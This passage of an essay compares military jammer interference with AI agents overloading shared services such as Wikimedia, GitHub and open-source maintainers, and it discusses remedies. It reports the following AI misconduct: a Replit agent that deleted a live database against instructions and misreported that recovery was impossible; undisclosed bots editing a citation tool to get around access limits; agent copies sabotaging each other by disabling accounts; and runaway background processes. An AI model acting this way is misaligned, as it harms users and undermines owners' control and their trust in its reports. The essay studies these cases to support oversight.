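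A year later, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) recommended much the same things: more transmitters of more kinds, and mobile equipment to record the signals present during a test. The office also planned to study how recent cuts to the testing workforce had affected the department's expertise. These shortages limit tests of how a system performs among all of a city's signals, but not a rough check of one jammer beside one radio.

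Counter-drone jammers create many of the conditions that caused the trouble in Iraq. Most drones depend on radio, and a jammer can stop one by blocking its control link or its GPS reception. *Ground Electronic Warfare* (Hoehn, 2019) cites a count of 235 counter-drone products from 155 manufacturers by February 2018, although not all of them were jammers. One hand-held model it describes jams both ordinary radio frequencies and GPS. No force would buy more than a few of these products, but neighbouring units, allies and police might each choose different ones, much as the American services did with their first convoy jammers.

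Drones are in some ways harder to protect from friendly jamming than convoy radios. A bomb trigger and a military radio are usually quite different devices, so engineers can often exploit a difference in frequency or timing. Friendly and hostile drones may be the same commercial model with the same control link, in which case a filter that protects the friendly drone would also protect the hostile one. The remaining options are to take turns jamming and flying, keep friendly drones out of the area, or give them different radios. GPS offers even less room for coordination, because its users can't switch to another channel when someone jams the one they share.

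Some counter-drone systems also operate around a lot of civilian equipment. Hoehn noted reports that British commercial airports were using one, and aircraft near an airport rely on radio to navigate and talk to controllers. Compatibility tests are therefore particularly important there, though the similarity to Iraq isn't evidence of how often counter-drone jammers have disrupted friendly drones or aircraft.

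## AI agents that disrupt the systems they share

An AI agent interferes with others when doing the task its owner gave it noticeably disrupts the work of another system or person that depends on the same resource, such as server capacity, a database or a reviewer's time. Whether an agent interferes depends on what else is using the resource, just as a jammer's compatibility depends on the radios used near it, so examining the agent alone won't reveal the interference.

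The word "noticeably" is needed because every request to a busy server delays the others a little. An agent counts as disruptive if the other users would have had clearly better service without it running.

Suppose an online shop has an agent check every price in its catalogue each night. If the agent checks the prices correctly, but its queries slow the database so much that customers can't pay, it has interfered with the checkout. If it enters the wrong prices, it has made an error at its own task. If hidden text on a supplier's web page gets it to email out the customer list, an outsider has hijacked it. And if it invents results to earn a better rating, it is pursuing a goal its owner doesn't want. The owner could find the wrong prices, and perhaps the invented results, by checking the agent's work. That check wouldn't reveal the interference, because the work would be correct and the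 evidence would be in the checkout's records.

Researchers have long studied a broader version of this problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called it "negative side effects" and gave the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that gets the job done faster. Interference is narrower because it requires someone else to be relying on the same resource. It can also come from thousands of agents at once, none of which would do harm alone.

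In July 2026, a model acted against a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test. This was misconduct, which falls outside the definition.

### A deleted database

An incident involving Replit, whose coding agent builds software from plain-language instructions, is harder to classify. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application when it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agent uses for development from those used by live applications.

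Deleting the database was an error at the agent's own task, because the agent had disobeyed a direct instruction and ruined the application it was supposed to be building. The case resembles interference in that the database was shared and the deletion harmed everything that relied on it, but Lemkin could see that the job had gone wrong without asking anyone else.

The answer would change if Lemkin had asked the agent to delete unused tables, and it had correctly removed tables that his application no longer needed but a colleague's reports did. Lemkin would have had every reason to be satisfied, and the colleague would have found the damage. Whether the deletion counts as an error depends on how much the owner asked for. If Lemkin had told the agent to "delete unused tables without breaking anything else in the company", the same deletion would be an error again. The definition therefore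 works best when owners give instructions about the task and don't mention others who share the system, which is probably most of the time.

### Crawlers and agents on Wikimedia's servers

For several years, the Wikimedia Foundation, the donor-funded organisation that hosts Wikipedia, has measured the load that automated traffic puts on its servers. It keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, so most human visits take few resources to serve. Crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI models. They also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to go to the core data centre.

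Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of this expensive traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). A bot's page view therefore produced, on average, about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's, so counting page views alone would badly understate the burden from bots.

The Wikimedia Foundation's total bandwidth use had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of bots, according to its *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. The crawlers also fetched pages from the foundation's bug tracker and code review site, which its engineers need for their work. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) singled out demand for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons.

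Small open-source projects have fewer resources to deal with AI crawlers. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he spent 20 to 100 percent of his working time in any given week fending them off. Techdirt noted that some companies had responded to crawlers by suing, which isn't a practical option for most such projects.

A crawler is ordinary software that follows links, so these figures reflect the AI industry's demand for data more than the behavior of agents. Agents have since put a similar load on the same servers. In October 2026 the foundation announced that agents it attributed to OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and run hundreds of thousands of queries on the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers, librarians and developers use to search Wikimedia's database of facts. The foundation said this traffic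 might have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

During that outage, half of the queries from outside timed out, and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). An engineering ticket from the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) seems to describe the same event. Timeouts returned to normal once engineers blocked requests that matched the scrapers' signatures, which is good evidence that scraping caused them, but not that OpenAI's agents were the scrapers. The engineers also planned to stop the service from throttling the process that feeds it new data, which suggests that the answers were stale because the service's defence against overload was also slowing its updates.

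This case fits the definition only in part. Reading public data to answer a question is a legitimate task, and the load it creates is interference. But the foundation also found edits by undisclosed bots, a few of which changed the settings of a citation tool, which might have let the agents fetch data from other sites through it. Other agents tried the same with a public note-taking tool and failed. Wikimedia requires bots that edit to declare themselves and get approval, and these bots had not. The edits and the attempted workarounds look more like misconduct, and the foundation used the word "rogue".

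### Outages at GitHub

GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing software code, has had the same kind of trouble on a much bigger scale. In October 2025 the company set out to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it was planning for thirtyfold, and it named the rapid growth of work done by agents as the main reason. A single pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, can involve a dozen internal systems, including storage, search, permissions and notifications, so extra load affects many parts of the site.

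Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was about six times as many as in March, and agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17 percent to more than 40 percent. These figures imply that agents produced more than half of the growth in pull requests. The rest came from people, many of whom presumably also had help from AI.

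GitHub had five incidents in August 2026. GitHub (2026) attributed two to outside suppliers and the other three to services running too close to their limits. Those three lasted 21 hours in total. The worst known one, on August 17, disrupted logins, pull requests and automated builds for more than seven and a half hours.

On that day, traffic to one data centre reached a new peak. A helper process that handled connections hit its limit on simultaneous requests, and no extra copies started because the automatic scaling rule monitored only the main service. Requests backed up until the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, also reached their limits. A bug then made client programs retry failed requests too often, which slowed the recovery. In *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, Hochstein (2026) classed this as another failure by saturation, less than a week after his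 post on an earlier GitHub incident.

Retries can turn a slight overload into a severe one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 110. If the clients gave up after one failure, about 9 percent of requests would fail. But if each client retries up to three times, the retries add to the load, which makes more requests fail, which causes more retries. When a fraction p of attempts fail, each request leads on average to this many attempts:

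1 + p + p² + p³

The load levels off at about 220 attempts a second, where the 55 percent that fail produce just enough retries to sustain it. Demand 10 percent above capacity therefore results in more than twice as many attempts as the service can handle. Retrying a failed request is normal and sensible for any one program, and an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds will look more capable than one that gives up.

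It is less certain how much of this was due to agents. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) said that AI-assisted and agentic work was driving much of its growth in traffic, but in the August report it blamed growth without attributing it to agents. *GitHub Outage* (2026) quotes the company's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, who wrote that monthly commits had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April, and that this growth "does not excuse these outages". It also quotes Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who had worked on overload protection at Google. He argued that the root cause was a design that collapsed when it should have turned away its least important traffic, rather than a shortage of capacity, since every system runs short somewhere.

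That is a fair criticism of GitHub and a reason not to blame agents alone. The case still fits the definition, which depends on whether other users lost service, not on whose fault it was. Either a sturdier GitHub or fewer agents would have reduced the disruption. Other failures at GitHub had nothing to do with agents. In April a faulty update had damaged 2,092 pull requests, and a separate overload probably came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

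The August outages affected developers around the world, whether or not they used agents. GitHub paid for an additional 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage over the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. It also corrected its scaling rules, began reviewing its limits on retries and improved its ability to shed load. Unlike Wikimedia, GitHub sells coding agents, so it earns money from some of the traffic that strains it.

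### Software flaws that arrive faster than fixes

People's time can be a shared resource too. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software before attackers do. Much of that software is open source and often maintained by volunteers. For each report, a maintainer has to read it, check whether the flaw is real, and write and release a fix, on top of their other work on the project.

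By November 2 the project's models had reported 37,966 findings. Anthropic had entered 7,349 of these in a public ledger, and 5,276 remained after it removed duplicates and withdrawn reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 217 of those were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, and 193 hadn't yet been sent. So about 4 percent of the flaws that had reached maintainers were marked as fixed.

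These counts come from the security firm VulnCheck. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by the firm, also reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than 50 years. That is implausibly long, and more likely reflects delays in recording fixes in the ledger than the time the work will take.

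Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own dashboard and concluded that only part of the criticism held up. The ledger leaves out a good deal because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use the model on their own products and fix what they find without announcing it. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, which gives it some commercial interest in how people judge a rival source.

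Anthropic hit this bottleneck before the maintainers did. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it acknowledged in October that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It responded by offering maintainers a free scanner on request, with the maintainers checking the findings themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Both measures get information to the projects sooner, but they move the checking from a large company's employees to the maintainers.

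Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real vulnerabilities of low severity. The 19 were errors in the agent's own task, so only the correct reports count as interference. Better accuracy would eliminate the errors but might increase the interference, because a maintainer can close a false report but has to repair a real flaw.

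This case fits the definition less well than the outages do. A maintainer benefits from learning of a real flaw, since an attacker might have found it first, and those who asked for the reports accepted the work. The evidence shows a long queue of reports and a heavy load of checking. It is reasonable to suppose that other work suffered, but nobody has published figures on what the maintainers left undone while they dealt with the reports.

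### Experiments with several agents

In all these cases, investigators had to reconstruct the cause afterwards. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, but researchers have done far fewer with groups of agents than with single agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) says the dangers of such groups are "systematically underappreciated and understudied", partly because making even a single advanced system safe is far from solved. It distinguishes between agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, agents whose goals conflict, and agents that collude when their owners want them to compete.

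In one of their demonstrations, language models controlling two cars had to make way for an emergency vehicle. A pair of general-purpose models failed to coordinate in 5 percent of trials. When the researchers trained one model on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones, the pair failed in 77.5 percent of trials. Each specialised model would presumably have done well among drivers who shared its conventions, so testing each one only with such drivers would have missed the problem.

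*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied agents using up a shared resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, and is empty by the end of the third. The experiment also had pasture and pollution versions.

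Only the most powerful models tested kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Communication was critical to the successes. The agents also did significantly better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The models date from 2024, and since stronger models did better, today's far stronger models would probably fail less often. But the test was easy in one respect, because the agents knew how many fish were left in the lake and could talk to each other. An agent sending queries to Wikidata usually doesn't know how busy the service is or who else is using it.

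*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. The study was about who gets good deals, not about system load. But if real buying agents behaved the same way, every seller would have a reason to respond as fast and as often as it could, which would add traffic to the systems the market runs on.

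A 2026 study, *Agents of Chaos*, came closer to real working conditions. Shapira and colleagues gave agents their own e-mail accounts, file storage and the ability to run programs, and had 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks. They described eleven failures. In one, a researcher got two agents to pass messages back and forth in a loop, and the agents started background processes with no set end. Others involved runaway use of computing resources and blocked services. Because the researchers were often trying to provoke failures, the study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

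None of these experiments measured how large numbers of agents affect an existing service that people also rely on. The closest evidence comes from the records of organisations such as GitHub and Wikimedia.

### What tests before release measure

Before releasing a model, developers test extensively how well it performs useful tasks, whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, whether planted instructions can hijack it, and whether it deceives its users or works against them. There appears to be no standard test for whether an agent disrupts the systems it shares with others.

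Some tests of useful work also check whether the agent damaged anything else. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real software project and a description of a fault, then runs the project's tests to check that the fault is gone and that features that worked before still work. Another benchmark, τ-bench, has an agent handle customer requests and compares the final database with what it should contain, so it would catch a wrongly deleted record. But both run on a private copy that nobody else is using, so an agent could make a thousand unnecessary queries and still get full marks.

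Security benchmarks don't measure how many reports a maintainer can handle in a week. In CyberGym, a model has to write an input that triggers a known flaw, and a program checks whether it works. Anthropic reported that the best models' success rate had risen from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, and that maintainers now received high-quality reports where they had once received mostly "slop". But success on known flaws doesn't guarantee useful reports on unknown ones. In Stenberg's results, 19 of 34 reports were rejected.

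Private copies are a sensible choice because they make results repeatable and keep an untested model away from real people's systems. A developer also can't know before release how many copies of its agent will run, or what other companies' agents will be doing at the same time. The pull requests that strained GitHub came from many products, so even a thorough test of any one product would not have predicted the total.

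Specialists also disagree about whether to treat the problem as a separate risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a category for harm from interactions among agents, such as cascading failures. One respondent feared that people would lose track of millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen. Another called such interactions "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Tests of single agents would not have caught an overload that arose only from the total traffic, though someone who takes the second view may expect such tests to catch most problems.

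For now, the people who run a shared service are usually the first to notice a disruption, and they may take a long time to identify its source. In May 2026, Wikimedia's engineers could see that scrapers were overloading the query service, but the foundation began investigating OpenAI's agents only after other organisations reported similar activity. It published its findings almost five months after the outage.

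## How far the comparison between jammers and AI agents holds

No published source appears to compare AI agents with counter-IED jammers. The nearest analogies come from other fields. Fierce Network's *Q&A* suggests that the telecom industry's experience of managing complex networks could be a blueprint for agents. Tech Policy Press compares agents to ships, which need navigation rules, tracking and ways to avoid collisions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares them to drivers. Training makes each driver safer, but roads also need traffic lights and speed limits. The argument below and the matching of jammer remedies to agent remedies therefore appear to be new, and none of these writers has endorsed them.

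1. The people who build or buy a new system judge it mainly by how well it does its own task.
2. Some harms arise only when the system operates alongside others that are already in place.
3. Nobody owns the resource that these systems share, or has a full list of what uses it.
4. Pressure to deploy shortens the checks that would reveal such harms.

Therefore, someone should examine compatibility separately, both before and during deployment.

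The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from these four premises. They explain how a harm can go unnoticed, but the argument also needs a fifth premise, that the checks would prevent enough harm to justify the effort. Several differences between jammers and agents affect whether that premise is true.

### Judging a system on its own task

The generals who ordered jammers based their standards on stopping bombs, and builders of agents also concentrate on the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, found that builders had reported capability benchmark results for nine of them but had disclosed any results from internal safety tests for only five. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmarks for web agents mostly keep the tasks fixed and vary the agent. The scores therefore describe the agent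 and reveal little about its effect on the website.

One objection is that wasteful agents also cost their owners money. A thousand unnecessary queries take time and computing power, so even a selfish company has a reason to cut them. The interests of agent owners and websites do sometimes coincide. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, offers agents a plain-text version of its documentation pages. Jesus and Morrison report in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* that this cut the amount of text an agent had to process by up to 80 percent, which saves the agent's owner money and the site bandwidth.

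But the owner pays to run the model and usually doesn't pay to run the servers the agent queries. An agent can write a short program that queries a server continuously without using the model again, and running that program costs the owner almost nothing.

### Harms that appear only in combination

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were asked to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Repeating a request is harmless when an agent has the queue to itself. But when these agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

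Anthropic attributed the result to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different instructions and come from different companies, so the experiment is an extreme case rather than a forecast.

The closest published idea to electromagnetic compatibility is "tool-space interference", the term Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses for reasonable tools or agents making each other less effective when they are present together. It examined 1,470 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. It found name collisions between 775 tools, and 32 servers each had a tool called "search". Any of these tools may work well alone, but an agent connected to two with the same name can't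 tell them apart unless its software renames them. This harms the agent's own work, so it is more like jammers disrupting each other than jammers disrupting radios.

Such failures can happen without AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an outage in which one system's correct output exceeded another's correct limit, so neither showed a fault when examined alone.

Sturdier services are worth building, but they don't remove the need to examine how agents and services affect each other. A sceptic could argue that a well-built service withstands any user, so the fault lies with services that don't. A former Google engineer made much the same criticism of GitHub's outages. But if an overloaded site protects its servers by refusing requests and can't tell agents from people, it will refuse people too. A volunteer who maintains software also can't add capacity the way a data centre can. The sceptic's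 argument would have applied to military radios as well. Better filters did eventually help, but until they arrived the troops had to cope with the radios they had.

### Who owns the shared resource

Premise 3 is too strong. American commanders in Iraq had the authority to assign frequencies to their own forces, and the Wikimedia Foundation owns its servers and can block any traffic to them. But neither had a reliable list of everything that was using those frequencies or servers. A more accurate premise is that nobody has both authority over the shared resource and a full list of what uses it.

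Compiling that list is particularly hard on the web because so much traffic is automated. PPC Land reported that in June 2026 Cloudflare attributed 57.4 percent of requests for web content to automated systems. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

The lack of a central authority over the internet also seriously limits how much of the jammer experience transfers. A military command can impose a frequency plan on every unit, but nobody can impose a similar plan on millions of websites and the thousands of companies that run agents. Military authority achieved less than it might seem to, though, since the services bought jammers separately and the plan didn't cover allies or civilians. A website's owner can also act on its own site immediately, without asking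 anyone.

The internet has no way to make separate owners act together. Websites have long posted rules for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt. Jesus and Morrison found one on 78 percent of the sites they checked from among the 200,000 most visited, but most were written for search engines, and only 4 percent of sites had used the file to state how AI may use their content. Obeying the file is also voluntary, and agents that act on a user's behalf often ignore it. Some of their makers argue that an agent sent by a person should have the same access as that person.

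### Pressure to deploy

The premise about pressure is the weakest of the four. In the jammer case, urgency explained only part of the failure to check for interference, and the same may be true of AI. A developer given another six months might spend them making the agent more capable rather than testing it for interference. There appears to be no public case of a developer planning an interference test and dropping it for lack of time.

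The argument holds without this premise, though. If developers wouldn't check for interference even when they had time, slower releases wouldn't solve the problem, and somebody would have to ask for the check specifically. That is a stronger reason than haste to examine compatibility separately. Anthropic expects that, by default, people will learn only "in production" what makes interactions between agents go well.

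### Where agents differ from jammers

Engineers can calculate radio interference from a few quantities, such as power, distance and frequency. No comparable formula predicts what an AI agent will do, because the agent chooses its own steps and may take some that its developer didn't foresee.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts. The sabotage was misconduct rather than interference in the narrow sense, but it arose from three ordinary instructions that happened to conflict. A list of known interactions would probably not have included it.

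The load that an agent creates is much easier to predict than its behaviour. Before release, the developer can measure how many requests the agent makes per task and estimate how many tasks users will give it. To use invented figures, if an agent makes 40 requests to a service per task and users give it a million tasks a day, the service will receive 40 million requests a day, or about 460 a second on average. The comparison with jammers is therefore closest for overload and looser for surprising behaviour, where the best protection is to watch the agent once it is running.

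Unlike a jammer, an agent can read a notice asking it to stop. Cloudflare's documentation pages, for example, contain hidden text that tells agents to fetch the plain-text version instead. Some agents can also settle conflicts by themselves. In the experiment with three programming languages, 98 percent of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

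Improvement of this kind may eventually make some checks unnecessary. But an agent can adapt only if it learns that there is a problem, and it can't tell from a slow server who else is waiting. Developers also train agents to distrust instructions on web pages, because hijackers put instructions there, so an agent that resists hijacking may ignore a legitimate request to slow down.

New jammer settings took weeks to reach Iraq, and engineers had to travel to Bagram for the Cosite filters. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, so it may be cheaper to release the agent, wait for complaints and fix what goes wrong.

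Repairing harm after release works when somebody notices the harm, can tell whose agent caused it and can reverse it. Tracing the agent can be slow, as Wikimedia found. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", tools for undoing an agent's actions, but acknowledge that some actions can't be undone. They also warn that easy rollbacks might make developers and users less careful, because the burden would fall on whoever operates the rollbacks. When people run agents on their own computers, no company can monitor them. Quick repair is a good reason to check agents less before release, as long as somebody checks them afterwards.

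**Stakes.** Soldiers could have died if the jammers had arrived a month later, whereas the release of an agent that compares prices can usually wait a week. Commercial developers therefore have less excuse for skipping a check than the Army had in 2003. But the harm they risk is usually smaller too, such as a slow website rather than a lost call for a medical helicopter. We can't conclude from the jammer case that the missing fifth premise is true of agents in general. The premise is easy to defend for a check that takes little work, such as counting an agent's requests, but much harder to defend for hundreds of combination tests on a shopping agent. Such tests might be worthwhile for agents in a hospital or an electricity grid. Some agents are also needed urgently. Anthropic's search for security flaws, for example, aims to find them before attackers do.

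When a jammer blocked the radio in its own vehicle, the crew noticed and could complain to its chain of command. The users whom an AI agent disrupts are mostly strangers to its owner, more like the Iraqi families and ambulance staff who lost phone service and had no obvious way to tell the American unit responsible. This strengthens the case for checking agents, because their owners may never get the kind of warning that led crews to switch off their jammers.

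### What the jammer remedies would be for agents

Most of the things that helped with jammers have a plausible counterpart for agents.

| For jammers | For AI agents |
|---|---|
| The Navy's list of radios and trackers to protect | A list of the services and people that the agent's work will affect |
| A trial on a few vehicles at Bagram | Release to a few users first, with measurements at the services they use |
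| Jammers and radios taking turns | Limits on how often an agent may send requests |
| Assigned frequencies | A label on each request that the receiving site can verify |
| Navy specialists with Army battalions | Staff who know both the agent and the local systems |
| Complaints and after-action reports | A channel through which outsiders can report disruption |
| Switching off the jammer | A stop control for the agent |

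#### Inventories

Nobody has a full inventory of agents and the services they affect, but several partial ones exist. Cloudflare publishes a directory of bots. A sample entry shows whether the operator or its users control the bot, and where a website can find the keys to verify it. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes a card on which an agent would state its identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, which is roughly what a spectrum manager would want to know about a transmitter.

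Microsoft recommends that the developers of MCP servers list the models they tested with and any known incompatibilities. Such documents are still very rare. In the scan that Jesus and Morrison reported, fewer than 15 sites had published either a card describing their MCP server or a standard catalogue of their interfaces. Cloudflare (2026) has updated these figures weekly since April, so the number may have risen.

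A company could make its own inventory without waiting for a standard, by recording every outside service its agent contacts during testing. The inventory would miss services the agent contacts only in unusual cases, but it would identify the ones most exposed to heavy traffic.

#### Staged release

Software companies commonly release a change to a small share of users first. There is little public evidence that agent developers use this stage to measure how a change affects other people's services.

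A small trial also reveals less about agents than it did about jammers. One jammer beside one radio was enough to expose the problem. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and already receives 80, and an agent will add 30 when fully released. Releasing it to 1 percent of users adds 0.3 requests a second, which nobody will notice, and the service becomes overloaded only after two-thirds of users have the agent. The developer has to scale up the trial measurement to the full release and find out how much spare capacity the service has.

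Tests of individual tools are further along. Microsoft released a free program that calls each tool on an MCP server and records the outputs and errors. Easterbrook and Payne recommend in *Tool-space Interference* that the marketplaces that distribute these servers test them, publish the results and reject servers that fall short. A marketplace is one of the few places where someone can require a compatibility check before an agent first uses a tool.

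#### Rate limits

Limits on requests are already common, and web servers have a standard reply, "429 Too Many Requests", for visitors who exceed them. Deciding whom to count is harder. A limit on each network address can block people who share one address and miss an agent that spreads its requests over several. Even a limit on each agent doesn't cap the total, because a thousand agents that each send one request a second still send a thousand a second together.

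Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with looser limits than the channels people use, to give agents a reason to use them. A site could then slow or close the agents' channel during an overload and keep serving people. This resembles giving jammers and radios different frequencies and has the same weakness, because it works only if most agents stay in their own channel.

#### Identification

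Web Bot Auth is the most developed proposal for identifying agents. An agent's operator creates two matching cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the published key, checks the signature with it, and can then log, limit or block all requests that include that address.

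*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft of the scheme, dated September 2026. It explains that a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the request, not who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. Signing is optional, an operator can abandon one address and start another, and the draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, so it is a poor defence against misconduct but a reasonable one against interference, which often comes from agents doing legitimate work.

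Some companies already use signed requests. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a programme that recognises agents by their signatures. Google has signed part of its bot traffic, according to NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*.

However, agents may lose access by identifying themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that declared what they were. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 19 percent. The share was 29 percent for retailers and 43 percent for the 35 travel sites. Some of these sites might have turned away any automated visitor, declared or not, so the figures don't isolate the effect of declaring. But they still give developers a reason to make an agent look like an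 ordinary browser. The law on this is unsettled. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a temporary order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent, in a dispute over the developer's choice not to identify the agent.

When an agent hasn't identified itself, its vendor may still be able to trace it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The vendor then searches its records for that text to find the agent's owner. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests on real agents when nobody was trying to evade them. This could shorten investigations like Wikimedia's, but the vendor has to cooperate, and the site must first guess which vendor to ask.

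#### Local specialists

The counterpart of the Navy's specialists would be someone in an organisation who knows what the agent does and which other teams rely on the same database. Many companies have engineers who look after shared systems, but there appear to be no public figures on how many have made anyone responsible for agents' effects.

Such a person might have little information about what an agent is doing. Twelve of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a limit. Chan and colleagues discuss "oversight layers", which flag an agent's actions so that a person or another system can approve or reject them, and some products already include a version of this. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's actions may approve a query without knowing that it will slow down the payroll system.

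#### Reporting

Eighteen of the 30 agents had a programme for reporting security flaws or paying people who find them. Even if the owner of a slow website works out which company to contact, the complaint may not fit any of the programme's categories, because a slow website isn't a security flaw in the agent. Some civil society groups accept wider reports of AI incidents, but Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that nothing committed governments or companies to respond to those reports. They pointed to aviation's confidential reporting as a model, because companies may otherwise keep quiet to protect their reputations.

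#### The off switch

A user can stop most agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents it covered, and no documented stop control for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, an owner could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which might discourage them from stopping a single agent that was causing trouble.

Switching off an agent should otherwise be easier than switching off a jammer was in Iraq, where a crew that did so lost its protection against bombs. However, the person who can stop an agent often doesn't know it is disrupting anyone. The operators of the affected site know, but they can block the agent only if they can identify its traffic.
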